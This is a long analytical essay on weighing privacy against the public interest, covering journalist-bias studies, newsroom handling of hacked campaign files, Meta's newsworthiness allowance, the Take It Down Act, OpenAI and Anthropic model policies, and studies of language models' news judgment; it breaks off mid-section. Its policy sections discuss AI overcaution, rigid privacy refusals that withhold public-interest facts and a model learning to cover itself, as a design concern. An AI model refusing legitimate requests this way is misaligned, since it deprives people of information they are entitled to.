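For a study published in 1996, Thomas Patterson and Wolfram Donsbach surveyed more than 1,300 journalists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Sweden, giving them the same hypothetical news situations. They asked the journalists to make decisions such as how newsworthy a story was and which headline or picture to use. They then compared these decisions with each journalist's political views.

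Journalists on both the left and the right were somewhat more likely to make choices that suited their own side. The link was modest everywhere, but it was strongest in countries with an openly partisan press, and stronger among newspaper journalists than broadcasters. For example, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that politics accounted for only about 2% of the variation in decisions. But a small lean can add up if most people in a newsroom lean the same way.

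People outside journalism show a similar tendency. In *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias*, Pashler and Heriot asked 569 people to rate how important invented stories would be to readers of a general newspaper. The stories came in six pairs, each on a controversial issue, with one story helping each side. On all six issues, people gave higher ratings to stories that helped their own side. Journalists seek comment from both sides to keep a story fair, but Pashler and Heriot point out that this cannot correct a bias in which stories they choose.

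The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles published in 2020. They emailed more than 13,000 American political journalists on behalf of a supposed state legislative candidate, asking if they would be interested in an interview. They randomly varied the candidate's politics, which makes this a swap test. As they report in The Conversation's *Claims of ideological bias among the media may be overblown*, the average journalist was to the left of Barack Obama, yet journalists were as likely to answer very conservative candidates as very progressive ones. Nor did they favor candidates who shared their views.

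The journalists didn't know that anyone was testing them, which is a great advantage over a questionnaire. In the accompanying survey, journalists rated avoiding ideological bias 8.5 out of 10 in importance, but Hassell told Salon (*Not fake news*) that what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. An earlier abstract by Hassell (2018), for a talk about a survey and audit of political reporters and editors, reported the opposite result, that reporters were more willing to express interest in candidates who matched their own politics. The published study deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests that the result may depend on the data or the analysis.

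The 1996 and 2020 findings can both be right, because they concern different decisions. In *Journalists may be liberal, but this doesn’t affect which candidates they choose*, Hassell, Holbein and Miles attribute the 2020 finding to journalists' training and strong professional norms of balance. These norms are easy to follow when a candidate states his party and asks for an interview, because any reporter can see that answering only Democrats would be unfair. They give much less guidance on which of two accurate headlines to put on a story about taxes. Answering an email also takes little effort, and a reporter who replies has not yet decided what to write.

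A newspaper may be partisan even if its reporters are neutral. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, a study of which party press releases reach the news, separates the preferences of journalists and editors from those of readers. A newspaper whose readers mostly support the sheriff candidate's opponent could have a commercial reason to print the letter.

None of these experiments tested whether journalists would expose something private. An editor might answer emails from both parties promptly and still find a medical record more relevant when it belongs to the candidate she dislikes. The obvious way to test this would be to send the clinic letter to hundreds of editors in a swap test.

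### Hacked and leaked campaign files

Three consecutive American presidential campaigns have come closer to that experiment than any research has. In each, newsrooms had to decide what to do with private files that could damage one side.

| Year | Material | How newsrooms got it | What most large newsrooms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman | Russian hackers stole them and WikiLeaks posted them online | Reported the contents for weeks |
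| 2020 | Files from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son | A repair-shop owner's copy reached the *New York Post* through Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer | Reported the dispute but little of the contents |
| 2024 | The Trump campaign's research file on JD Vance, his running mate | Hackers working for Iran stole it, and an anonymous sender emailed it to reporters | Reported the hack but withheld the file |

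In 2016 editors mostly held that if a document is genuine and newsworthy, its origin is no reason to suppress it. Some of the hacked Democratic emails easily met that test. They showed party officials, who were supposed to be neutral, favouring Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and included passages from her paid speeches to banks, which she had refused to release. Others, such as Podesta's advice on cooking risotto, revealed nothing the public needed to know. In December 2016 a *New York Times* reconstruction of the hack concluded that every major publication, including the *Times*, had become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence".

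That experience changed the advice editors received. In 2020 Janine Zacharia and Andrew Grotto of Stanford University urged newsrooms to abandon the old principle and to focus as much on who leaked a document, and why, as on its contents. That year the *Washington Post* told its staff not to rush, and to consult senior editors about a leak's newsworthiness, authenticity and origin before reporting on it.

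The *New York Post* published its first laptop story on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the election. Other newsrooms said they could not verify the files, and Giuliani had not let them examine the drive. He told the *Times* that he had chosen the *Post* because others would try to contradict the material before publishing it. An editor at NPR, the public radio network, went further, saying NPR did not want to waste time on "stories that are not really stories".

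In 2022 the *Times* and the *Washington Post* both authenticated some of the emails. Experts working for the *Post* could verify nearly 22,000 of about 129,000, and said careless handling of the drive had made most of the data impossible to check. So caution was reasonable in October 2020, but NPR's stated reason was not, because nobody could know the story had no substance without checking it.

Editors gave different reasons again in 2024. *Politico*, which began receiving the Trump files in July, said the documents' origin was more newsworthy than their contents. Matt Murray, executive editor of the *Washington Post*, said newsrooms had paused to consider the leaker's motives and the material did not seem new enough.

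Both sides accuse newsrooms of partisanship. Conservatives say that newsrooms buried the story of Hunter Biden's laptop to help Joe Biden, only weeks after the *Times* had published years of Trump's confidential tax data. The *Times* said that its sources had legal access to the tax data and that it had checked parts of the data against other records. The data also concerned a candidate's own finances, while Hunter Biden was not running for office. These differences justify holding the laptop files until someone could check them, and treating Hunter Biden's drug use as private, but they would not justify ignoring a verified email about whether he had traded on his father's office.

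Liberals compare 2016, when newsrooms published files that hurt a Democrat, with 2024, when they withheld one that might have hurt a Republican. Foreign governments had stolen the files in both cases. The files' origin can't explain the difference, since American intelligence agencies publicly blamed Russia on 7 October 2016, the day the Podesta emails began to appear.

Availability explains part of the difference between the two cases. Anyone could read the emails on WikiLeaks, so a newspaper could not have kept them private by ignoring them. In 2024 the newsrooms that received the Vance file could keep it from the public, at least for a while. Under both British codes, it matters how far material is already in the public domain. But large newsrooms still reported little of the Vance file's contents after the journalist Ken Klippenstein posted the whole file online that September.

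The Vance file consisted largely of public material, including his well-known past criticism of Trump. One of the Podesta emails contained a similar list of weaknesses, in which Clinton's staff had marked potentially damaging passages in her speeches, but voters had not been able to read those speeches. This is a good reason to give the emails more coverage, though not to run weeks of stories about campaign gossip.

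A change of policy after 2016 fits the three decisions better than party loyalty alone. Publishing hurt the Democrats in 2016, while restraint helped them in 2020 and the Republicans in 2024. A policy change also fits the advice that editors were getting. But there are only three cases, and the content differed each time, so a modest partisan leaning of the kind Patterson and Donsbach found could still have influenced how hard reporters worked to verify the laptop.

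Under the British proportionality test, editors could also have reported the party officials' favouritism without the details about risotto, or any new fact in the Vance file without his home address, which Klippenstein's version included. Most of the reasons now on record are ones editors gave to other journalists after they had decided. Notes made at the time, like those the British handbook recommends, would show whether each newsroom had asked the same questions about Clinton, Biden and Trump.

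## The exceptions that platforms and AI developers write for themselves

Unlike an editor, who decides what to publish before readers see it, a social media company usually makes decisions about material it did not choose, after it has been posted. The company writes its own rules for these decisions and its own exceptions to them. AI developers do much the same when they tell their models how to answer questions about real people.

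### Meta's newsworthiness allowance

In September 2016 a Norwegian writer posted a famous Vietnam War photograph on Facebook. It shows a nine-year-old girl, naked and badly burned, running from a napalm attack. Facebook removed it under its ban on nude images of children. When Norway's prime minister posted the picture in protest, Facebook deleted that post too, then gave in and restored the photograph. The ban was sensible for almost every image it covered, but it gave moderators no way to make an exception for a historic news photograph.

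The company, now called Meta, responded a month later. As Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* explains, the newsworthiness allowance lets a post stay up although it may break the rules, if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Ordinary reviewers assess the post first and can then escalate it to the company's Content Policy team. The main considerations are whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, and whether it gives voice to views that people are debating as part of a political process. Meta also considers

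- the country's circumstances, such as an election or a war
- whether the speech concerns government or politics
- the country's political structure, including whether its press is free.

From 2019 until 2021, the company generally treated politicians' posts as newsworthy. It no longer presumes that anyone's posts are newsworthy, although it can still consider who the speaker is.

Suppose a user posts the clinic letter and a reviewer finds that it breaks a rule against sharing medical records. An election is under way and the post is about a candidate, so two of the factors favour leaving it up. The case for leaving up the on-duty letter is stronger, because an officer who drives drunk threatens public safety. But none of Meta's published factors concerns the person the post exposes, whereas the European lists include how well known he is and how long ago the events took place. A reviewer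 who used only Meta's factors would have no reason to treat the twenty-year letter differently from the original, unless she considered its age when assessing the harm.

Meta says it removes even newsworthy posts when leaving them up presents a risk of physical, emotional or financial harm. This rule is hard to apply as written, because almost any exposure of a named person carries some risk of emotional harm. Taken alone, it would require removing the on-duty letter as well as the original. In practice Meta considers how large the risk is, as one of its published examples shows.

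### A video of prisoners of war

In the example, a video shows men in uniform beating and mocking men in a different uniform. The caption identified the attackers as Azerbaijani soldiers, and the victims were Armenian prisoners of war. Meta's rules forbid revealing the identity of prisoners of war during a conflict because doing so can endanger them.

Meta judged that the danger was not high. It had no evidence that anyone in the conflict had used such videos to mistreat the prisoners further, and similar videos were already available elsewhere. The videos also drew attention to the prisoners' conditions and to possible violations of international humanitarian law, and they could help campaigns and court cases against those responsible. Meta left the post up behind a warning screen. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review its decisions, upheld the result.

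The public interest here was very strong, because the video may have been evidence of a war crime. Meta's reasoning about harm is weaker. Outsiders can rarely see what happens to prisoners during a war, so a lack of evidence of reprisals is only slightly reassuring. The point about similar videos becomes circular if every platform relies on it. A warning screen protects viewers from a shock but doesn't keep prisoners from being identified, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. Blurring the prisoners' faces would have protected them and preserved most of the evidence, but Meta was choosing between leaving the video up and taking it down, much as Google can only keep or remove a whole link.

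Meta describes three other allowances on the same page. One was for footage of alleged police brutality in Colombia with a slur audible in the background. Another was for a Ukrainian defence ministry video that briefly shows a charred body. The third was for a film clip with bare breasts, which a Brazilian politician posted while criticising the government's neglect of cinema. In all three, the main risk was that the post would offend or disturb viewers. The prisoners' video is the only one that resembles the clinic letter, because the harm fell on someone the post identified.

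### Forty-four decisions in a year

Meta has published four annual counts of the allowances it documented. The shares and the last column follow from its figures.

| Year (June to June) | Allowances | For politicians | Politicians' share | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68 | 13 | 19% | 55 |
| 2022–23 | 69 | 9 | 13% | 60 |
| 2023–24 | 32 | 14 | 44% | 18 |
| 2024–25 | 44 | 20 | 45% | 24 |

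Each count appeared in August, but by September 2026 Meta had not added one for the year to June 2026.

The politicians' share more than tripled in the third year, mainly because allowances for everyone else fell from 60 to 18. Meta doesn't explain the fall. Many countries held elections in 2024, which might account for the increase in allowances for politicians but not the decrease for other people. Part of the decline was in "scaled" allowances, which cover something like a phrase wherever it appears and fell from 17 to 6. One scaled allowance can cover many posts, so the totals don't measure how much material stayed up.

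Even so, Meta makes very few newsworthiness decisions. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter. If the quarterly figure is 200 billion, the 44 decisions in the latest year come to about one for every 18 billion posts. People ask Google to delist more than 44 links in an average hour, and European law entitles them to a decision. A post usually gets a newsworthiness decision only if somebody at Meta thinks to escalate it.

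One charitable explanation is that Meta rarely needs an exception because its ordinary rules already permit most newsworthy posts. Another is that Meta removes most newsworthy posts that break a rule. The Colombian video supports the second explanation, because protest footage must pick up slurs in the background far more often than Meta grants allowances. Meta reports that it removed less than 0.1% of content incorrectly, but this figure probably doesn't help decide between the explanations, since removing a newsworthy post that broke a rule would presumably count as correct.

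Famous posts are also more likely to get Meta's attention. A photograph that angers a prime minister will reach the Content Policy team, while a post about a county sheriff's race may never get past the first reviewer. Meta doesn't publish how many posts it considered and rejected, or which parties the 20 politicians belonged to, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate or check whether one side does better.

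### The Take It Down Act

Meta could abolish its newsworthiness allowance at any time, but American law now requires platforms to remove content in one area. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. It applies to both real images and "digital forgeries", which are realistic fakes made with AI or other software.

The Act makes it a crime to publish such images, and this is where the public-interest exception appears. If the image is real and shows an adult, prosecutors must prove four main things:

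- The publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when someone made or obtained the image.
- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows "is not a matter of public concern".
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication caused it.

The offence for fakes of adults includes the same condition about public concern, but requires a lack of consent instead of an expectation of privacy. The offences for images of children have no such condition and depend on the publisher's intent, for example to humiliate the child. Congress did not define public concern, so judges and juries will have to use the nearly circular definitions from *Snyder*.

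Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This applies mainly to services that host what their users post. The person has to identify the image, sign the request and state a good-faith belief that they did not consent to publication. They don't have to address whether the image is a matter of public concern, and the Act does not let a platform refuse on that ground.

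The difference would matter in a case like Katie Hill's. In 2019 the *Daily Mail* published nude photographs of Hill, then a member of Congress, including one that appeared to show her with a campaign worker she was accused of having an affair with. A Los Angeles judge dismissed her suit against the paper in 2021, reasoning that the pictures were a matter of public concern because they bore on her character and fitness for office. Today, anyone prosecuted for posting the photographs on Facebook could argue the same, but Facebook would still have to remove them at her request. Read literally, the duty would even cover the photograph from Vietnam if the woman in it asked for its removal.

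Platform staff, or their software, therefore have to decide whether the image is intimate, whether it shows the person making the request and whether that person consented, but not whether the public should see it. The Act protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith, but not if they leave one up in good faith. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also take action against platforms that fail to comply. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to grant doubtful requests.

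This is still a defensible rule. An intimate image can spread widely within hours, very few such images matter to the public, and removing one doesn't stop people from describing what it showed. A newspaper could have reported Hill's alleged affair without the photographs, just as Gawker could have reported Hulk Hogan's without the video. The drawback is that the rule also removes the rare image that is itself the evidence. A balancing test would allow those images to stay up, but it would also give every platform a reason to delay removals.

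The Act doesn't apply to the clinic letter, which is text. It also doesn't apply to a fake picture of the sheriff candidate slumped over the wheel of a patrol car, because the picture isn't intimate. In both cases, a chatbot has only its developer's instructions to follow.

### OpenAI's rule on private information

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to decline requests for private or sensitive details about a person, including details already on the internet. The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build products on the model can override it.

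OpenAI gives public figures less protection. Its models should be able to provide information about them that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". In its example, a user asks for the Toronto mayor's phone number, and the model should give the number of the mayor's office but withhold her personal one. OpenAI also counts refusing to give the office number as a violation.

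The document has no public-interest exception. OpenAI classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, along with instructions for making weapons, and lets models produce it only when transforming text the user supplied. OpenAI allows no other "contextual" exception, such as one for historical purposes, and none for a "good cause", including research that seems legitimate.

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT whether the sheriff candidate has ever had a drinking problem, and a web search finds the clinic letter on an obscure blog. The model should decline, because the letter is medical and hardly anyone has seen it. If instead every newspaper in the county has reported that he drove drunk on duty, that fact is generally public, but repeating it could make him lose the election. If losing an election counts as harm, the allowance for public figures excludes some of the facts that voters most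 need, since evidence of misconduct usually harms whoever committed it. OpenAI probably has dangers such as stalking and harassment in mind, as the phone number suggests, and could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about the public interest.

If the user pastes in the letter, however, models should summarise it, and OpenAI tells them to assume that the user has the right to share it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a table of names and phone numbers. The rule treats the private citizen's letter the same as the candidate's, so a neighbour can get a summary of a stolen letter about an ordinary man even though the voter who asks about an armed officer gets nothing. OpenAI can block some misuse by other means, such as monitoring, but the rule itself depends on who supplied the text, not on whom the text is about.

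OpenAI already uses a method that could fix this. Its March 2026 account of the document describes "decision rubrics", which list considerations for models to balance in grey areas. Under the rubric on side effects, for instance, models should avoid irreversible actions and keep their actions proportionate to the task. OpenAI also compares its approach to a constitution that needs case law to resolve messy cases. The 2025 privacy section had no such rubric, and its examples, which are about contact details, offer little guidance on a candidate's medical history.

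OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenagers, and mention no change on privacy. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, and aims to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

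Comparing the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's explanation of what the highest-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on avoiding "exposing private personal information" and less on preventing physical harm. He thinks this is a bad change, though he considers the two versions similar in practice. If he is right about the emphasis, privacy has become a more prominent reason for firm refusals. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older version's example of the mayor's phone number has the same weakness.

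### Anthropic's preference for judgment

By contrast, Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that it generally prefers developing good values and judgment in its Claude models to giving them strict rules. It compares Claude to a senior professional whom an employer trusts to act on experience without a checklist.

They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule in cases where the rule makes no sense. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. Similarly, a model trained to refuse every question about an official's health might learn to avoid controversy rather than to protect people's privacy.

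The constitution has no fixed rule on personal information. Privacy appears among many values that Claude should weigh, and so does access to information. But several of the more general principles that Askell and colleagues set out apply to the clinic letter:

- Claude should consider the interests of people outside the conversation, as a builder follows safety codes that protect people other than the client.
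- Claude needs a better reason to do something unasked than to do what a user requests. It should therefore be slower to volunteer the candidate's treatment in an answer about the sheriff's race than to summarise a letter that a reporter has pasted in.
- Causing harm directly is generally worse than helping somebody who then freely chooses to cause it.
- Refusing is never automatically safe, because being unhelpful also has costs.

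Together these principles favour summarising the on-duty letter and being careful with the private citizen's. They don't settle what Claude should do with the original letter, and two careful readers could easily disagree about it. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

They also say they would choose a rule if mistakes are severe, if the model's judgment may be unreliable, or if flexibility would invite manipulation. Home addresses seem to meet all three conditions, because a stalker can do serious harm with one, Claude can't see who is asking, and anybody can claim to be a journalist. A candidate's medical history is less suited to a rule, as the on-duty letter shows. By Anthropic's own reasoning, the best policy on personal information would combine a few firm prohibitions with judgment about the rest. Anthropic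 may already have such a policy, since it also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, and Askell and colleagues say that it may not publish all of them widely.

### Other developers' policies

Other large developers' published rules mostly address what customers may do with a model. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) bars people from using personal data without legally required consent, but Google may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. This is a true public-interest exception, though Google decides when it applies and lists no factors for deciding. The policy for Meta's Llama 4 models (2025) forbids users to disclose or infer private information, including health information, unless they have the legal right to do so. Whether a disclosure is allowed depends on national law, so the same newspaper story about the candidate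 could comply with the policy in the United States and break it in Britain. The 2025 acceptable use policy of xAI, which makes the Grok models, simply forbids violating a person's privacy.

The table applies the more detailed texts to the five versions of the letter. The second column assumes the model found the letter on an obscure website.

| Letter | Model Spec (2025), a voter asks | Model Spec (2025), a user pastes it in | Claude's constitution | Meta's allowance, a user posts it |
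|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Decline | Summarise | Unclear | Unclear |
| Other party | Decline | Summarise | Unclear | Unclear |
| Private citizen | Decline | Summarise | Weigh his interests heavily | Remove |
| Twenty years | Decline | Summarise | Weaker case for naming him | Unclear |
| On duty | Decline, unless the driving is already widely known | Summarise | Probably summarise | Leave up, if anyone escalates it |

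OpenAI's columns are the easiest to predict and depend the least on the facts. None of the texts gives any reason to treat the two parties differently, but a clear rule leaves much less room for a political leaning to affect the outcome than a text with an unclear result. This is the best argument for OpenAI's approach, though it depends on the model following the rule.

### Written rules and learned patterns

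A model may not follow a rule the way its wording suggests. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces Facebook's policy on hate speech. The company started in 2004 without a clear policy on permitted content and formed a team to write one in 2009. Its hate speech policy changed from broad standards into increasingly specific rules, at least until January 2025, when Meta announced looser restrictions and a greater reliance on user reports. Meanwhile, the company gave more of the enforcement to AI, including language models. Keydar and colleagues argue that this enforcement works more like a standard, because a model responds flexibly to the context of each post and people can't easily predict the result.

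They call the new arrangement "rules by the millions". A language model has learned a huge number of fine distinctions, each of which works like a small rule for a particular context. A model that enforces a ban on posting health information about named people might remove the clinic letter when the caption is a joke and leave it up when the caption reads like a news report. That could be a good distinction, but nobody at the company wrote it down, and the person who posted the joke can't look it up.

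These patterns resemble rules in Kaplow's sense because training fixes their content before anyone posts the letter. But much of a rule's value comes from people being able to read it in advance, and people can discover these patterns only by trying cases, as they would with a standard. Calling them rules is therefore a little misleading, and Keydar and colleagues are right that the usual distinction doesn't fit well. Their case study concerns hate speech, where moderators mostly judge the post itself. Judgments about the public interest also depend on facts outside the post, such as whether the man is running for office, so the gap between the written policy and the model's decisions could well be wider.

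The gap also affects the reasons people receive. Keydar and colleagues explain that someone who applies a rule can justify the result briefly by naming the category, while someone who balances interests has to discuss them. When a model weighs the context of a post but the platform tells the user only which rule the post broke, the user doesn't get the discussion that the decision required. Human moderators can also leave this out, but a supervisor can ask them how they reached the decision.

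Meta reported in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement. If these systems learn to leave up posts that look like news, they will in effect grant newsworthiness allowances that never reach the Content Policy team or appear in its annual count. This might benefit a county reporter whose story would never have been escalated, but also someone who has learned to make gossip look like reporting.

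The same problem limits any comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models still apply the rules they are trained to follow through learned patterns, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. As written, OpenAI's rule on private information is more predictable than Claude's constitution, but only tests on actual cases can show whether OpenAI's models are also more predictable than Claude.

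## Whether language models agree with editors and review boards

Most researchers who compare language models with editors have studied which stories deserve attention. This is an easier question than whether to name a man mentioned in a clinic letter. A model that picks a dull story may waste a reporter's time, but it doesn't expose anyone's private information. The results are still relevant to the harder question, because a model has to recognise why a sheriff's election is news before it can weigh the public interest against a candidate's privacy.

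### Finding leads and rating them

In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, researchers at Northwestern University tested their prompt, which lists four news qualities, on five OpenAI models with version dates from August 2024 to August 2025. Three of the researchers read 20 trade-press articles about AI in newsrooms, picked out 75 uses of AI as possible leads, and rated each one's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The models then did the same.

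The best model at finding leads, o3, found 72 of the 75 and raised 7 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its leads that were real, was 72/79, or 0.91. Its recall, the share of real leads that it found, was 72/75, or 0.96. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

o3's F1 score is 0.94. A model can't get a high F1 by flagging every lead, because its precision would be low, or by flagging only the lead it is most confident about, because its recall would be low. GPT-5, the newest of the five models, scored only 0.755 because it missed 15 leads and wrongly flagged 24 others, so newer models aren't always better at this task.

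The models did much worse at rating the leads. They matched the average score of the three researchers 14% to 46% of the time and came within one point 72% to 92% of the time, with o4-mini scoring highest on the second measure. But coming within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale. A model that answers 3 fails only if the right answer is 1 or 5, and random ratings would pass 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the right answer.

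Giving every lead the same score, the average of all the human ratings, would have produced smaller squared errors than any of the five models did. The published figures imply that this score would also have been within one point of the human rating about 86% of the time, if the human ratings roughly followed a bell curve. Only o4-mini did clearly better than that. The models' ratings rose and fell somewhat with the human ones (correlations of 0.23 to 0.52), so the models weren't guessing, but they rated most leads too high.

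The researchers then ran the system for a week with o3. It extracted 274 possible leads from 89 articles, and a reporter on the team who covers the subject checked a random sample of 20. The reporter and the model gave the same rating 27% of the time and came within one point 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their average ratings were close, at 3.47 and 3.27, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the disagreement.

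The model overrated vague ideas, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and underrated tools that had already changed how a newsroom worked. The reporter knew the subject well enough to tell the two apart. Similarly, an editor in the sheriff's county knows, for instance, that the last sheriff resigned over his drinking, and that could change her mind about the letter. The system was still a useful filter, since three of the leads that the model and the reporter both rated highly were new to the reporter.

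### Twenty-seven editors and thirty articles

The Northwestern researchers wrote the prompt and also supplied the human ratings. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) used outside judges. They recruited 30 experienced editors from European public broadcasters, 27 of whom took part, to rate 30 articles for in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach. Eight models, all from 2024, rated English versions of the same articles.

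Mel and Noir measured the editors' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between articles. The correlation ranged from 0.75 for the forward-looking quality to 0.94 for in-depth analysis, and they describe the agreement as good overall. However, they used the version that measures the reliability of the panel's average, which can be reliable even when individual editors' ratings aren't. If ten editors contributed to each average, for example, 0.75 for the panel would correspond to about 0.23 for a single editor, and 0.94 to about 0.62.

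The individual ratings varied about as much as those figures suggest. One editor's average score for diversity was 0.18 and another's was 3.2, although the two may not have rated all the same articles.

To compare the models with the panel, Mel and Noir took the five articles that the editors rated highest on average and counted how many were in each model's top five.

| Models | Articles shared with the editors' top five |
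|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, Mistral NeMo | 4 |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3 70B | 3 |
| Command R+, Mistral Large, WizardLM-2 | 2 |

Mel and Noir report the best result as a 75% overlap, but their lists show four articles out of five, or 80%. Five articles picked at random would include fewer than one of the editors' choices on average, so even the weakest models did better than chance. With only 30 articles, the differences between models may be luck. Mistral NeMo, a small model, beat the much larger Mistral Large from the same company.

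The models also made the same mistakes. Six of the eight put article 28 in their top five, although the editors didn't, and only two included article 12, which the editors ranked third. Taking a majority vote across several models would therefore not remove these errors.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret if the people don't agree with each other. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, a short paper from 2025, Cheema, Azimi and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 on a task that sounds almost factual. The models had to mark the passages in news articles that showed four news values: how recent the events were, how near they were, whether they involved elite people or organisations, and whether the tone was positive or negative. Two people with a computer science background marked the same 20 articles,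 half real news and half fake.

The two annotators averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, ranging from 0.13 to 0.76 across articles, which is close to the 0.39 for the two invented editors who disagreed on 30 of 100 stories. The best model, Qwen2, had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.72 when given two worked examples. On timeliness, it scored 0.67 against one annotator and 0.43 against the other. Its answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the choice of annotator.

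Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that every story has a right answer, and that each editor independently finds it with probability p. Two editors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate editors make yes-or-no judgments with independent errors and agree on 70% of stories, each is right about 82% of the time. A model that was always right would then match each editor on only 82% of stories and appear to be wrong on the rest. A model that matched them on 70% would be as accurate as the editors. One that matched them on 75% would be right about 90% of the time, so a small difference in agreement can mean a large difference in accuracy.

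Researchers in the Northwestern study agreed with each other even less, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.03 to 0.29. Those figures somewhat overstate their disagreement, because unweighted kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. But with raters this far apart, a model that matched one of them perfectly would still have low agreement with the others.

Averaging more editors raises the ceiling by cancelling out their random errors, which is why the European panel was a better yardstick than any one of its members. Averaging works less well when editors disagree on principle. If half would publish the clinic letter because voters come first and half would withhold it because patients do, the average is a position nobody holds. The assumption that every story has a right answer may also fail in such a case. A researcher could report cases of principled disagreement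 separately from the rest. A model should match nearly every editor on the on-duty letter, but on the original clinic letter it can only side with one group.

Which group a model agrees with may depend on who trained it and how. In *Going with the Mainstream*, Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, questions from an international survey of journalists about their role, methods and ethics. Its answers were most like those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers had a background in television, and less like those of journalists who were part-time, right-leaning or without a degree. Kang and colleagues don't claim that the model would lean the same way when working on a story. But a newspaper that tests a model only against its own senior staff may find high agreement because the model's answers already resemble those of journalists like them,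 and learn little about how editors elsewhere would decide.

### From choosing stories to weighing harm

A decision to expose someone requires a model to apply a rule and its exceptions, which the studies of news selection did not test. Suzor and Nelson (2024) ran a closer test in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, giving GPT-4 Meta's hate speech policy and the posts that Meta's Oversight Board had ruled on under it. Many of these posts are hard to judge because the meaning of the offensive words depends on context. A person may quote a slur to condemn it, or use one that their own community has reclaimed.

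Suzor and Nelson broke the policy into small steps and gave the model a chain of prompts, one for each step. They found that the model could approximate the Board's decisions and explanations in "almost all current cases". This is impressive because the Board picks a tiny fraction of appeals, many of them difficult. If the finding holds up, a model can do more than spot forbidden words and can follow a long policy with exceptions.

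The result is worth following up, but the pilot was mainly qualitative and gives no rate of agreement. Suzor and Nelson also refined the prompts on the same cases they used to judge them, and added some of the model's failures to the prompt as examples, so the results probably overstate how well the model would do on new cases. The Board publishes its decisions with full reasons, so GPT-4 may also have seen some of them in training. Suzor and Nelson list unseen posts and sensitivity to the wording of prompts among the challenges.

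Hate speech decisions also depend mostly on the post itself, while the decision about the clinic letter depends on facts outside it, such as whether the man is running for office. None of the studies reviewed here tests whether a model can judge, as the letter requires, if a public-interest exception justifies revealing a private fact about a real person, so none measures how often models agree with judges, editors or review boards on that question. A model's ability to find 96% of the leads in trade articles doesn't show how well it would make this judgment.

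The news industry has given little attention to newsworthiness and public-interest judgments when planning its own tests of language models. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) describes a Northwestern project that brought together 23 journalists in the summer of 2025 to imagine a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. They named six core uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting content into other forms, background research, and fact-checking. Deciding whether to publish was not among them. The omission makes sense if journalists want to keep that decision for themselves, but a model still makes part of it whenever it includes or omits a name in a summary.

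Such a benchmark would be difficult to build. CJR notes that open collections of newsroom material raise questions of confidentiality, and a collection of the private facts that editors decided to withhold would be a serious breach of privacy. Famous court cases are public, but a model asked about Naomi Campbell's treatment may repeat the ruling from its training data. Invented cases avoid both problems, but many editors would also have to judge them.

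### Race in missing-person stories

Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) used invented cases in *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* to study whether a missing person's race affects a model's decision to recommend coverage. American news media have long given disproportionate attention to missing white women, which the journalist Gwen Ifill called "missing white woman syndrome". A model trained on decades of news might well have learned the same pattern.

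Long and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 and early 2025 to act as an assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, a model read 20 fictional cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. The researchers assigned race and gender at random, so the other details of the cases could not explain a consistent preference for one group.

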